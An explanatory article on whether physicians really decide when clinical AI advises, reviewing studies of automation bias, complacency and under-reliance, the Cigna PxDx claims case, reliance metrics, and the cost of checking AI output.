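# Keeping the Physician as Decision-Maker in Clinical AI, and the Problem of Automation Complacency

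## What it means for a physician to decide when an AI advises

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment. Older systems applied handwritten rules. Many current ones learn from data, and the newest use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can write and answer questions in ordinary language. Hospitals and regulators mostly rely on the same safeguard for all of them: a physician reviews the output, catches the mistakes and makes the final decision.

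That safeguard works only if the physician checks the AI's advice. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's role as changing "from decision-maker to AI reviewer" and warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. One well-known reason is automation complacency, in which people check an automated system less because it is usually right. The problem is older than AI and comes less from laziness than from how people divide their attention.

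### Where the physician approves the output

Image tools mark suspicious areas on an X-ray, a mammogram or a photograph of the skin. A radiologist who signs the report approves the tool's output, including the places where it marked nothing, though signing probably doesn't feel like approving those.

Risk-score software combines vital signs, laboratory results and other data into an estimate, for example of a patient's chance of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and raises an alert if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Often the physician has no form to sign, and approves a high score by ordering antibiotics or a low one by continuing with other work.

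With an LLM assistant, the moment of approval depends on how the clinic has set it up. If the physician types a question into a chat window, approval comes when the physician turns the answer into an order or a line in the patient's record, which may not show where the idea came from. Other assistants run during the visit, such as *AI Consult*, an LLM tool in primary care that raises red warnings about parts of a visit. The clinician can reject its advice just by leaving a warning red, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) tracks how often clinicians finish with a warning still red.

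Some AI tools listen to the consultation and write the note, and others draft replies to patients' messages. The physician approves the draft by signing the note or sending the reply. To check a draft note, the physician has to compare it with what they remember of the consultation. AHRQ points out that people retain information better when they produce it themselves, so clinicians who use a digital scribe may remember fewer details about the patient. This may make the note harder for them to check.

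### Deciding and signing off

Physicians generally say that the decision is theirs. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with general practice trainees in Germany, one trainee said of LLM answers, "I just need to have seen it, but I make the decision." Three participants admitted to cases in which an output had come close to swaying them strongly. A physician's signature doesn't show whether they decided on an answer or only saw it, so other evidence is needed to tell the difference.

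A workable test puts four questions about the moment of approval:

- Does the physician have evidence about the patient apart from the AI's answer?
- Is there time to use that evidence?
- Could the physician decide otherwise without penalty?
- Would the physician notice a typical error?

If any answer is no, the physician is signing off rather than deciding.

A radiologist can easily get independent evidence from the image on the screen, but this is harder for a physician who reads only the record from which the software drew its advice. *Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a discharge algorithm that sends a patient home for physical therapy, although the patient cannot walk on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs. Someone who has talked to the patient can catch this error, but someone who only checks the recommendation against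 the same chart probably can't, however carefully they read.

A physician who has the evidence also needs time to assess it. Saadeh and colleagues argue that if nobody could assess the grounds for a recommendation within a reasonable clinical time frame, the product delivers "decision substitution", even if the vendor calls it decision support. Without any formal penalty, extra paperwork or a queue of waiting patients may be enough to discourage a physician from overriding the AI (rejecting or changing its recommendation).

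The question about typical errors is the easiest to forget. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern people can learn, from random errors, which do not. If a skin tool tends to misjudge lesions under hair, a dermatologist can learn to check those more carefully. However diligent physicians are, they can catch random errors only when their other evidence happens to expose them.

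In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) arrive at a similar list from medical ethics. They argue that a clinician cannot meaningfully supervise a system without enough knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge it. Both lists describe the conditions for a decision, not its result. A physician who agrees with a very good AI 99 times in 100 may still be making every decision, and frequent disagreement may be a sign of deciding badly.

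### A signature in 1.2 seconds

Claims review at Cigna, a large US health insurer, clearly failed the test, with two caveats. The software, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), was rule-based and did not learn from data, and the decision was whether Cigna would pay for care the patient had already received. PxDx checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which Cigna considered the procedure necessary. If it was not, the claim went to one of the company's medical directors for denial.

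In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said that fifty claims took ten seconds.

One denial was for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. That was a strange requirement, since this test is how a deficiency would be documented. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

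If the former employees' account is right, the signing doctors had no evidence beyond the mismatch and no time to look for any, so they could not have noticed a typical error, such as a justified test with an incomplete code. It is less clear whether they could have decided otherwise without penalty. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards on the PxDx cases they had cleared, but ProPublica did not report that the company punished anyone for opening a file.

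Cigna disputes the account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described the software as "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". A Cigna fact sheet adds that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, that 94% of the claims it reviews are automatically sent for payment, and that medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match and have no incentive to deny them. Physicians can also resubmit a claim with an updated code. The 94% is relevant to how much harm the system did but not to the test, because those claims required no medical judgement. The fact sheet gives no alternative figure for the time spent on a denial.

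A federal judge in Sacramento let part of a proposed class action against Cigna proceed, given that Cigna itself requires a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. As of August 2026 the parties were still taking depositions, and their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed a late October date for the plaintiffs' class certification brief.

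### Automation bias, complacency and their opposite

PxDx left its doctors almost no chance to check. The more common problem in a clinic is that physicians don't check even when they could, at least in principle.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. For example, an emergency physician might read the machine's printed interpretation of an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) without working through the tracing. Complacency is insufficient monitoring of an automated system, and it tends to grow with good experience of that system. A radiologist whose image tool has been right for months might start only glancing at the scans it leaves unmarked. One physician in *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* predicted this kind of complacency, saying, "I simply wouldn't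 check it anymore".

These habits lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when an LLM recommends penicillin and the physician prescribes it to a patient who is allergic to it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a physician fails to report a small fracture because the image tool marked nothing. Omission errors are harder to study in ordinary practice because there is no bad advice to identify afterwards.

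Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one has seen, which can be a colleague's diagnosis or the physician's own first guess as well as an AI's suggestion. For example, an AI might suggest pneumonia, and the physician might keep treating pneumonia after a clear chest X-ray and a swollen leg have made a blood clot in the lung more likely. An anchored physician may gather plenty of evidence and still give it too little weight.

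Most of this vocabulary came to medicine from aviation. As autopilots and warning systems took over parts of flying, pilots spent more of their time monitoring, and researchers began to study why crews missed failures in equipment that nearly always worked. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought together research on complacency and automation bias. They attributed both to people with several tasks shifting their attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. Goddard and colleagues (2012), in *Automation bias*, reviewed the evidence with clinical decision support in mind. Saadeh and colleagues apply the attentional account to medicine and conclude that if complacency is partly "learned carelessness", expertise does not protect against it.

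Physicians can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice without justification. Researchers on automation call this disuse, and the literature on AI advice usually calls it under-reliance. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that it too can harm clinical performance, particularly where clinicians see the advice as untrustworthy or as a constraint on their judgement. A hospital could eliminate automation bias by telling its physicians to ignore the software, but some patients would be worse off. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

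### Measuring both faults

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a way to measure each side separately. The physician first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. Cases where the two agreed from the start drop out, because nobody can tell from them whom the physician relied on. Two ratios describe the informative cases that remain. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the physician was wrong and the AI right:

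$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the physician switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases where the physician was wrong and the AI right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the physician was right and the AI wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the physician kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the physician was right and the AI wrong}}$$

In an invented set of 100 cases, the physicians and the AI are both right in 60 and both wrong in 10. Only the AI is right in 20, and only the physicians are right in 10. The physicians switch to the AI's correct answer in 13 of the 20 cases, a RAIR of 65%, and keep their own correct answer in 6 of the 10, an RSR of 60%. If nothing changes in the cases where both were right or both wrong, the physicians go from 70 correct answers to 60 + 13 + 6 = 79.

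That looks like a success, and on balance it is one. But four patients who would have had the right diagnosis now have the wrong one, and the average gives no hint of them. Other patterns of behaviour reach about the same score:

| Behaviour | RAIR | RSR | Correct final answers | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physicians above | 65% | 60% | 79 of 100 | 4 |
| More deferential physicians | 85% | 20% | 79 of 100 | 8 |
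| Physicians who always follow the AI | 100% | 0% | 80 of 100 | 10 |

Judged by accuracy alone, the physicians who never exercise any judgement come out best. The reason is simple arithmetic. In this example

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.60 + 0.20 \times \text{RAIR} + 0.10 \times \text{RSR}$$

and the two weights are just the shares of cases in which only the AI, or only the physician, is right. Whenever the AI is more accurate than the physician, RAIR carries the larger weight. So the better the AI gets relative to its users, the less a collapse in RSR will show up in the average.

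Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard than improvement, requiring the physician and AI together to outperform both the physician alone and the AI alone. The physicians in the top row don't meet it, because they score 79 with the AI's advice and the AI alone scores 80. They would score 81 if they resisted the wrong advice in 8 cases instead of 6.

Physicians in different studies have scored very differently on these two measures. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists on images of skin lesions and measured a RAIR of about 10% and an RSR of 85.6%. These physicians were rarely misled, but they also rejected most of the helpful advice, and their accuracy rose by only 1% on average. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician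 accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found that both rates were close to 64% and that accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Their RSR is much less certain than their RAIR because it is based on only 48 decisions, compared with 171. This is a general problem in studying good AI systems, because they give physicians few wrong answers to resist.

A composite score can mislead in the same way as accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the format of the advice. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of cases) as without them (40.0%).

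*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Of these, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 10 reported RAIR, and 9 reported RSR. The participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were lay people or crowd workers, so most of this literature provides little direct evidence about physicians. Computing RAIR or RSR also requires a record of what the physician thought before seeing the advice, so a hospital that stores only the final diagnosis cannot compute either ratio.

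## What physicians do when the AI is wrong

Researchers studying how physicians handle an AI's mistakes usually have to plant them. Qazi and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, then a widely used LLM, in a trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026. They recruited only physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs. This made the trial a fair test of whether doctors who know how these systems fail will catch the failures, as hospitals often hope.

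### Errors in half the cases

In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients from vignettes (written cases) and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's advice. Half had access to the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six patients. Everyone could also use conventional reference sources. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives a time limit of 75 minutes, or about twelve minutes a patient. According to the registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

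Under the plan in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed them, their top choice and sensible next steps. The graders did not know which group each physician was in. The group shown planted errors scored about 14 percentage points lower than the other group. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, gives their accuracies as 76% and 90%, respectively.

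The 14 points understate what happened to a physician who read a flawed recommendation. They are an average over all six patients, and only three of those came with errors. They also include physicians who never looked at the advice, since only about 70% of each group consulted it. If the errors did no harm in the clean cases or to the physicians who ignored GPT-4o, the loss $d$ among those who read flawed advice follows from

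$$14 \approx 0.5 \times 0.7 \times d, \qquad d \approx 40 \text{ points.}$$

This is rough, because both assumptions could be off, but the effect on a misled physician was probably much larger than the headline figure.

The gap may overstate the harm of wrong advice, because the comparison group had good advice and the gap also includes the loss of that help. Suppose these physicians would have scored 80% with no AI. Then, on Ashoo's figures, good advice raised their score by 10 points and the flawed set lowered it by only 4. If they would have scored 90% alone, the whole 14-point gap is harm. A hospital deciding whether to use this software would want to know which is true, but the trial had no group without AI.

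*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) included a baseline without AI explanations, though it tested 111 novice medical students rather than physicians. Students who saw misleading AI explanations were significantly less accurate than those who saw none, while correct explanations brought no significant gain.

The missing groups also limit what the trial can say about training. Ashoo reports that the AI course made no difference to automation bias. But every participant had taken the course, so nobody knows how untrained physicians would have done on the same cases. They might have lost 14 points, or 25. What the trial does establish is that 20 hours of training left plenty of room for error, which is bad enough for a hospital that was counting on training alone. (The same group has since tested warning cues on 72 AI-trained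 physicians.)

### Would a human consultant have done the same damage?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to the trial's interpretation. They argue that a drop in scores after wrong AI advice need not show a bias specific to automation, because wrong information from a human consultant also harms a physician's reasoning. For example, a specialist who mistakenly writes "probably gallstones" on a referral can also mislead a colleague.

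The objection leaves the drop itself alone and concerns the name for it. To call it automation bias is to make a claim about cause, namely that physicians check advice less, or follow it more, because it comes from a machine. Testing that claim requires a group that the trial did not have:

| Group | Advice | Presented as coming from | In the Qazi trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-4o's own | AI | Yes |
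| B | Errors in three of six cases | AI | Yes |
| C | The same text as B, errors included | A human specialist | No |
| D | None | – | No |

If B and C did equally badly, Zwaan and colleagues would be right, and the trial would have measured a general tendency to accept plausible advice. If B did worse than C, the bias would be specific to automation. B might even do better, since some physicians distrust AI. Comparing B with D would show how much harm the wrong advice did beyond the loss of good advice. The groups would also have to be larger than the 25 physicians each in the registered plan. That size was enough to detect a difference of 8 points, but changing only the label could easily have a smaller effect.

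Recent evidence leans towards the objectors. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated consultation advice from an AI as highly as advice from a human specialist, and followed it at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. Labelling advice as AI-generated may therefore matter little in general. It could still matter when the advice is wrong, if physicians are more or less likely to question a dubious suggestion from a machine than one from a colleague.

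The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. If physicians trust machines in particular too much, then teaching them about machines should help. If they trust any plausible advice too much, courses about LLMs would address the wrong problem, and it would make more sense to have physicians form their own view before they see anyone else's. Even then, AI would make this weakness more harmful, because a consultant sees only a few patients a day, while software can comment on every patient.

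### Spotting a false statement

The Qazi trial measured physicians' scores, which are indirect evidence that they missed errors. A study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026 measured detection directly. According to Ashoo, junior clinicians in simulated encounters received medical information from GPT-4o that contained hallucinations (false statements that an LLM presents as fact). The clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians detected none.

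Detection did not improve as the clinical stakes rose, which Ashoo considers the most important result for emergency and intensive care. Relying on a physician's review makes more sense if physicians look harder when more depends on the answer. These clinicians may have been unable to see the errors, however hard they looked. It may also be that, because the study was a simulation, they had little reason to be more careful with an imaginary patient who might die than with one who had a rash. The two explanations call for different remedies, and the detection rate doesn't show which is right.

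A detection rate alone also doesn't measure how good someone's judgement is, because a clinician who marked every sentence as false would catch every hallucination without telling true sentences from false ones. Still, 15.8% is so low that it's hard to call these clinicians a working safety check. Ashoo warns against extending the figure to experienced attending physicians.

### Sixty patients who contradict the AI

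Clinicians might miss a false statement because they don't know the relevant fact. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ruled out that explanation by showing physicians the contrary evidence, one patient at a time.

The two experiments had a total of 223 participants, recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform. All said they worked as doctors, but nobody checked their licences. Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The participant chose whether to give each patient the drug and saw at once whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the chance of recovery was the same in both groups. In the first experiment the drug helped everyone equally, and in the second it helped no one. At the end, participants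 rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The right answer was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Given the drug, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 78% |
| Given the drug, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
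| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct effectiveness | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the label would have hurt patients. About ten more of the 30 patients in the "low sensitivity" group went without the drug than in the "high sensitivity" group. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so this would have meant about five fewer recoveries per physician. In the second experiment, physicians gave a useless drug to most of the patients for whom the AI recommended it, and kept believing that it worked.

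In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability significantly affected how they treated patients. Vinas and colleagues had expected physicians who were enthusiastic about AI to follow the labels more closely. If this result holds up, a hospital can't protect itself from the AI's errors by giving the software to physicians who are sceptical of AI.

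Some of what these physicians did was reasonable. The instructions didn't say whether anyone had validated the classification, and Vinas and colleagues think participants probably assumed that someone had. The evidence against the labels was also noisy. A typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With samples that small, the two recovery rates would differ by 14 percentage points or more about a third of the time by chance alone. A physician who trusted the label at first had some reason to keep trusting it after 60 patients, though probably not as much as the ratings suggest.

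The mistaken belief that the useless drug worked may have little to do with AI. The ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 are both close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so many physicians may have reported how often patients recovered after taking the drug and overlooked how often they recovered without it. Vinas and colleagues chose a high recovery rate for the second experiment because earlier research had found that high rates encourage this mistake. The effect of the AI's label is the gap between the two groups, about 20 points in each experiment.

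Even that gap may not depend on AI. In two earlier experiments, the same researchers gave the task to anonymous internet users without presenting the classification as an AI's, and found the same pattern. This supports Zwaan and colleagues, although lay people and physicians might respond to a label for different reasons.

### How much experience protects

A radiology study had found a similar result in 2023, three years before the Qazi trial. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested how radiologists respond to suggested BI-RADS categories, the standard grades for how suspicious a mammogram looks. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, though the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the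 next 40 were wrong.

When the AI's suggestion was right, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced readers 81.3%, and very experienced readers 82.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Experience therefore mattered much more when the advice was wrong. A department that tracked only its average accuracy while the software was working well would see little difference between junior and senior readers.

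As in the Qazi trial, these gaps are differences between performance with right advice and performance with wrong advice. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI. The software presumably raised the inexperienced readers' score to 79.7%, and they might have scored well below that without it.

A later mammography study tracked radiologists' eye movements as well as their answers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI wrongly suggested a mammogram showed no cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked less often, and for less time, at the cancers the AI had missed. These are omission errors, and the eye movements suggest that many of the radiologists hardly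 looked at the cancer, rather than examining it carefully and then deferring to the AI.

Evidence from dermatology also suggests that knowledge protects physicians to some degree. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that explained its reasoning about skin conditions. Wrong advice influenced people with more clinical training much less, but training did not eliminate the effect. The physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues, in contrast, behaved much like the general public, but they faced an invented disease with an invented drug, so their medical training could not help them. Training seems to protect physicians when they know something relevant to the case. There is much less evidence that it makes people better at doubting a machine in general.

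### A system that is wrong 2.3% of the time

In these experiments the AI is wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, instead tested physicians with PulmoFoundation, a system that reads microscope slides of lung tissue. It made few mistakes, and none were planted by the researchers. Eight pathologists, four senior and four junior, each diagnosed the same 658 cases twice, once with the AI's prediction on the screen and once without it. The two readings were at least four weeks apart, and their order was randomized. This produced 5,264 pairs of readings.

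The AI helped. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, all eight pathologists improved, and the median time per case fell from 95 seconds to 76. The junior pathologists gained 12.5 points and the senior ones 4.4. But the prediction on the screen was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and these went as follows:

| When the displayed prediction was wrong | Readings |
|---|---|
| Final diagnosis correct | 26 |
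| Final diagnosis matched the AI's error; pathologist right without AI | 12 |
| Final diagnosis matched the AI's error; pathologist also wrong without AI | 81 |
| Final diagnosis wrong in some other way | 1 |
| Total | 120 |

Guo and colleagues write that pathologists "adopted the erroneous label" in 77.5% of these readings, which is the 12 and the 81 together. "Adopted" is too strong for the 81, because those pathologists got the same case wrong without AI. Some of the tasks offered only two answers, such as benign or malignant, so a mistaken pathologist and a mistaken AI had to give the same one. The AI did not turn a right answer into a wrong one in these 81 readings, but it may still have done some harm, because its agreement can make a mistake look verified (false confirmation).

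The trial makes the AI look like a clear success but the physician's review look like a weak safeguard. Pathologists who were wrong alone were right with the AI in 477 readings, while those who were right alone were wrong with it in 12, or 0.2% of all readings. But when the AI was wrong, the physician's review caught the mistake 26 times in 120. Which result matters more depends on whether one is asking how the AI affects diagnoses, as a hospital might, or how reliably physicians catch its mistakes, as a regulator might.

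Even the 12 readings may not all reflect automation bias. The pathologists read the cases without AI in a separate session, sometimes weeks after the assisted one, and a pathologist may read the same case differently the second time. In about 20 other readings, a pathologist who had been right without AI was wrong with it even though the prediction shown was correct, which automation bias can hardly explain. The sample of AI errors is also small. All eight pathologists read every case, so the 120 wrong predictions came from only 15 cases, and a few unusually deceptive slides could account for much of the result.

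The counts can also be used to estimate Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios, if the separate unassisted reading is treated as a first opinion. When the AI was wrong, pathologists kept at most 26 of 38 right answers (an RSR of 68%). This is close to Chanda and colleagues' 64% and well below the figure for the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study. When the AI was right, pathologists corrected about 57% of their own mistakes (the RAIR).

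The pathologists also often relied on the AI too little. In about 350 readings, the pathologist was wrong both with and without the AI, even though the correct diagnosis was on the screen. This was nearly thirty times the number of correct diagnoses that became wrong with the AI. A pathologist who copied every prediction would have been right 97.7% of the time, six points better than the pathologists did with the AI's help. In this trial, ignoring good advice caused more errors than automation bias, which is the focus of Guo and colleagues' discussion of risk. The trial ran at a single institution, and the margin could shrink or vanish where the AI performs less well.

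### From the experiment to the clinic

How often the AI errs is the most obvious difference between the studies. Errors turned up in half the cases for one group in the Qazi trial, in 30% of the later cases for Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists and in 2.3% of readings with PulmoFoundation. Planted errors are useful for estimating what happens once the AI is wrong. They say little about total harm, which also depends on how often the AI is wrong when the physician would have been right:

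$$\text{diagnoses spoiled} = \text{share of cases with AI wrong and physician right} \times (1 - \text{RSR})$$

Multiplying the RSR from an experiment with many errors by a real system's low error rate would be a mistake, however, because RSR could be lower in a clinic than in the laboratory. Physicians who keep meeting errors may become suspicious. Those who have worked with a reliable system for a year have had much longer to stop checking than the participants in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, which used ten correct suggestions to build trust. The errors themselves may also differ, because researchers plant mistakes that a competent doctor should be able to recognise, and a real system's mistakes may be harder to spot.

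Many of the participants were near the start of their careers. The hallucination study tested junior clinicians, and Teng and colleagues tested students. The Qazi trial was open to doctors with provisional registration, and half of the PulmoFoundation pathologists had less than five years' experience in the subspecialty. The exception was Vinas and colleagues' experiments, whose participants averaged 13 and 11 years in the profession. Given what Dratsch and colleagues found about experience, results from beginners probably exaggerate the risk for senior physicians, but they are less misleading for a hospital where junior doctors do most of the night work.

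*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of LLM advice have used written cases or structured tasks. In a written case, someone has already chosen the relevant facts, and the physician can't ask another question, re-examine the patient or arrange a follow-up. Any of these might expose a bad recommendation, so written cases may make physicians look more gullible than they are.

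*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that compared the notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could tell the notes apart barely better than chance, which the paper presents as strong evidence that physicians weren't copying the chatbot's content. But nobody planted errors in the trial. If PreA's content was mostly what the physicians would have written anyway, their notes would look the same whether or not they had checked it.

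Vignettes are also easier than clinic work in one respect. The physicians in the Qazi trial had about twelve minutes for each patient and no other patients waiting, and rejecting the AI's advice had no downside for them.

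## Why disagreeing with the AI costs more than agreeing

In a clinic, rejecting the AI's advice usually has a downside, starting with the time it takes. Rejecting a recommendation takes several steps, while accepting it takes one click, or none if the software has already filled in the order.

An LLM assistant recommends the reduced dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, for an 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), "because of her age". A physician who wants to disagree responsibly has to:

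1. Notice that something may be wrong. That is hard here, because a lower dose for an older patient sounds prudent.
2. Check the source. The drug's US label does describe a reduced dose.
3. Check the interpretation. The label requires two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and a raised creatinine level (a sign of poor kidney function). Age alone isn't enough.
4. Rebuild the argument for this patient. Her creatinine is normal, but the last weight in her record is 63 kg, from two years ago, so someone has to weigh her.
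5. Form an alternative. If she still weighs 63 kg she should get the full dose, and the physician will want to look at her bleeding risk and other drugs before ordering it.
6. Document the decision, often with a reason for the override.

If the scales show 59 kg, the AI's dose was right, and the physician has done most of this work only to agree with it. The physician has to do the checking before knowing whether there is an error to find.

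According to Ashoo, confirming that a source exists and contains the claim is straightforward, but confirming that the AI interpreted it correctly is cumbersome. Ashoo asks "who has the time" to check whether the combined evidence supports the conclusion for a particular patient. A physician who reads the studies, weighs them and reaches a conclusion has done most of the work the AI was supposed to save.

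When software flags a patient as high risk, clinicians often have to check the underlying data, acknowledge the alert and record whether they agree, even if their own assessment was already clear. Modi (2026) calls this "verification work" in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*. In some organisations, clinicians feel they must explain more when they ignore the AI than when they follow it, especially if managers track overrides. Following the advice can then seem safer than using their own judgement, and fear of lawsuits may add to this pressure. Modi's article is a perspective piece, so it shows that the pressure exists but not how common it is.

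### What a check is worth

A check is worth making when

$$p \times d \times H > C$$

where $p$ is the chance that the AI is wrong, $d$ the chance that the check finds the error, $H$ the harm averted and $C$ the cost of checking. Harm and cost need the same unit, so let $H$ be the number of minutes of a physician's time that would be worth spending to prevent the harm. Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and finds half of all errors, and the average error does 60 minutes' worth of harm.

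| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one check | 3 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| Cost of one check | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Checks needed to find one error | 20 | 200 |
| Time spent to find one error | 40 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |

If a check takes four minutes and the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, each check takes just as long but is a tenth as valuable. At a 1% error rate, a check is worth the time only if the error would do more than 400 minutes' worth of harm. That easily justifies checking for a wrong dose that could lead to a stroke, but not for a clumsy sentence in a letter. So a physician who checks less as the AI improves isn't necessarily being careless.

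Patients may be better off too. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the physician checks everything but catches only half the errors, 5% of outputs go through with an error. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the physician checks nothing, 1% do. But the total number of errors also depends on volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency where AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. In the clinic above, more errors would get through than before only if the physician handled more than five times as many AI outputs. That could happen in a clinic that goes from a single image tool to a scribe, a message drafter and an LLM assistant.

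The model also overstates the physician's performance by holding $d$ constant as AI errors become rarer. People who search images for a target miss it disproportionately often when it is rare. *The message matters* reports the same effect outside the laboratory, where initial breast screening misses an estimated 20–40% of cancers and research on expert mammographers has identified rarity as one cause. If rarer AI errors brought $d$ down from 50% to 30%, the value of a check would fall to 0.18 minutes, about one-seventeenth of its starting value. Applying the effect to AI errors is an inference, because the screening studies concern rare cancers rather than rare software mistakes, and a wrong allergy in a note isn't a visual target.

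### Who pays for the check

The physician spends the time $C$, but the patient bears most of the harm $H$, such as a stroke. Physicians share some of that harm because they care about their patients and can themselves be hurt by a serious mistake. If a physician felt one-tenth of the harm, the break-even point at a 1% error rate would rise from 400 minutes' worth of harm to 4,000. When the harm falls between those two figures, checking is worthwhile overall but not for the physician who has to do it. Even a completely selfless physician faces a version of this problem, because the time spent checking is taken from the next patient.

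Paying physicians to get the answer right doesn't solve it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a worker who reviews an AI's output with effort $e$ and catches an error with probability $q(e)$:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - p\,(1 - q(e))$$

With a bonus $B$ for each correct output, effort raises the worker's expected pay by $B \times p \times q(e)$. When $p$ falls from 10% to 1%, the bonus must be ten times as large to motivate the same effort, and the required bonus grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. In the example above, a physician who checks everything is right in 99.5% of cases, and one who checks nothing is right in 99%. A hospital that looked only at results would need a great many cases to tell them apart.

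Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call a closely related result the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they argue that an organisation might rationally delay adopting a better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system to keep people engaged. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which recruiters can do worse with a high-performing algorithm than with a weaker one because they stop making an effort.

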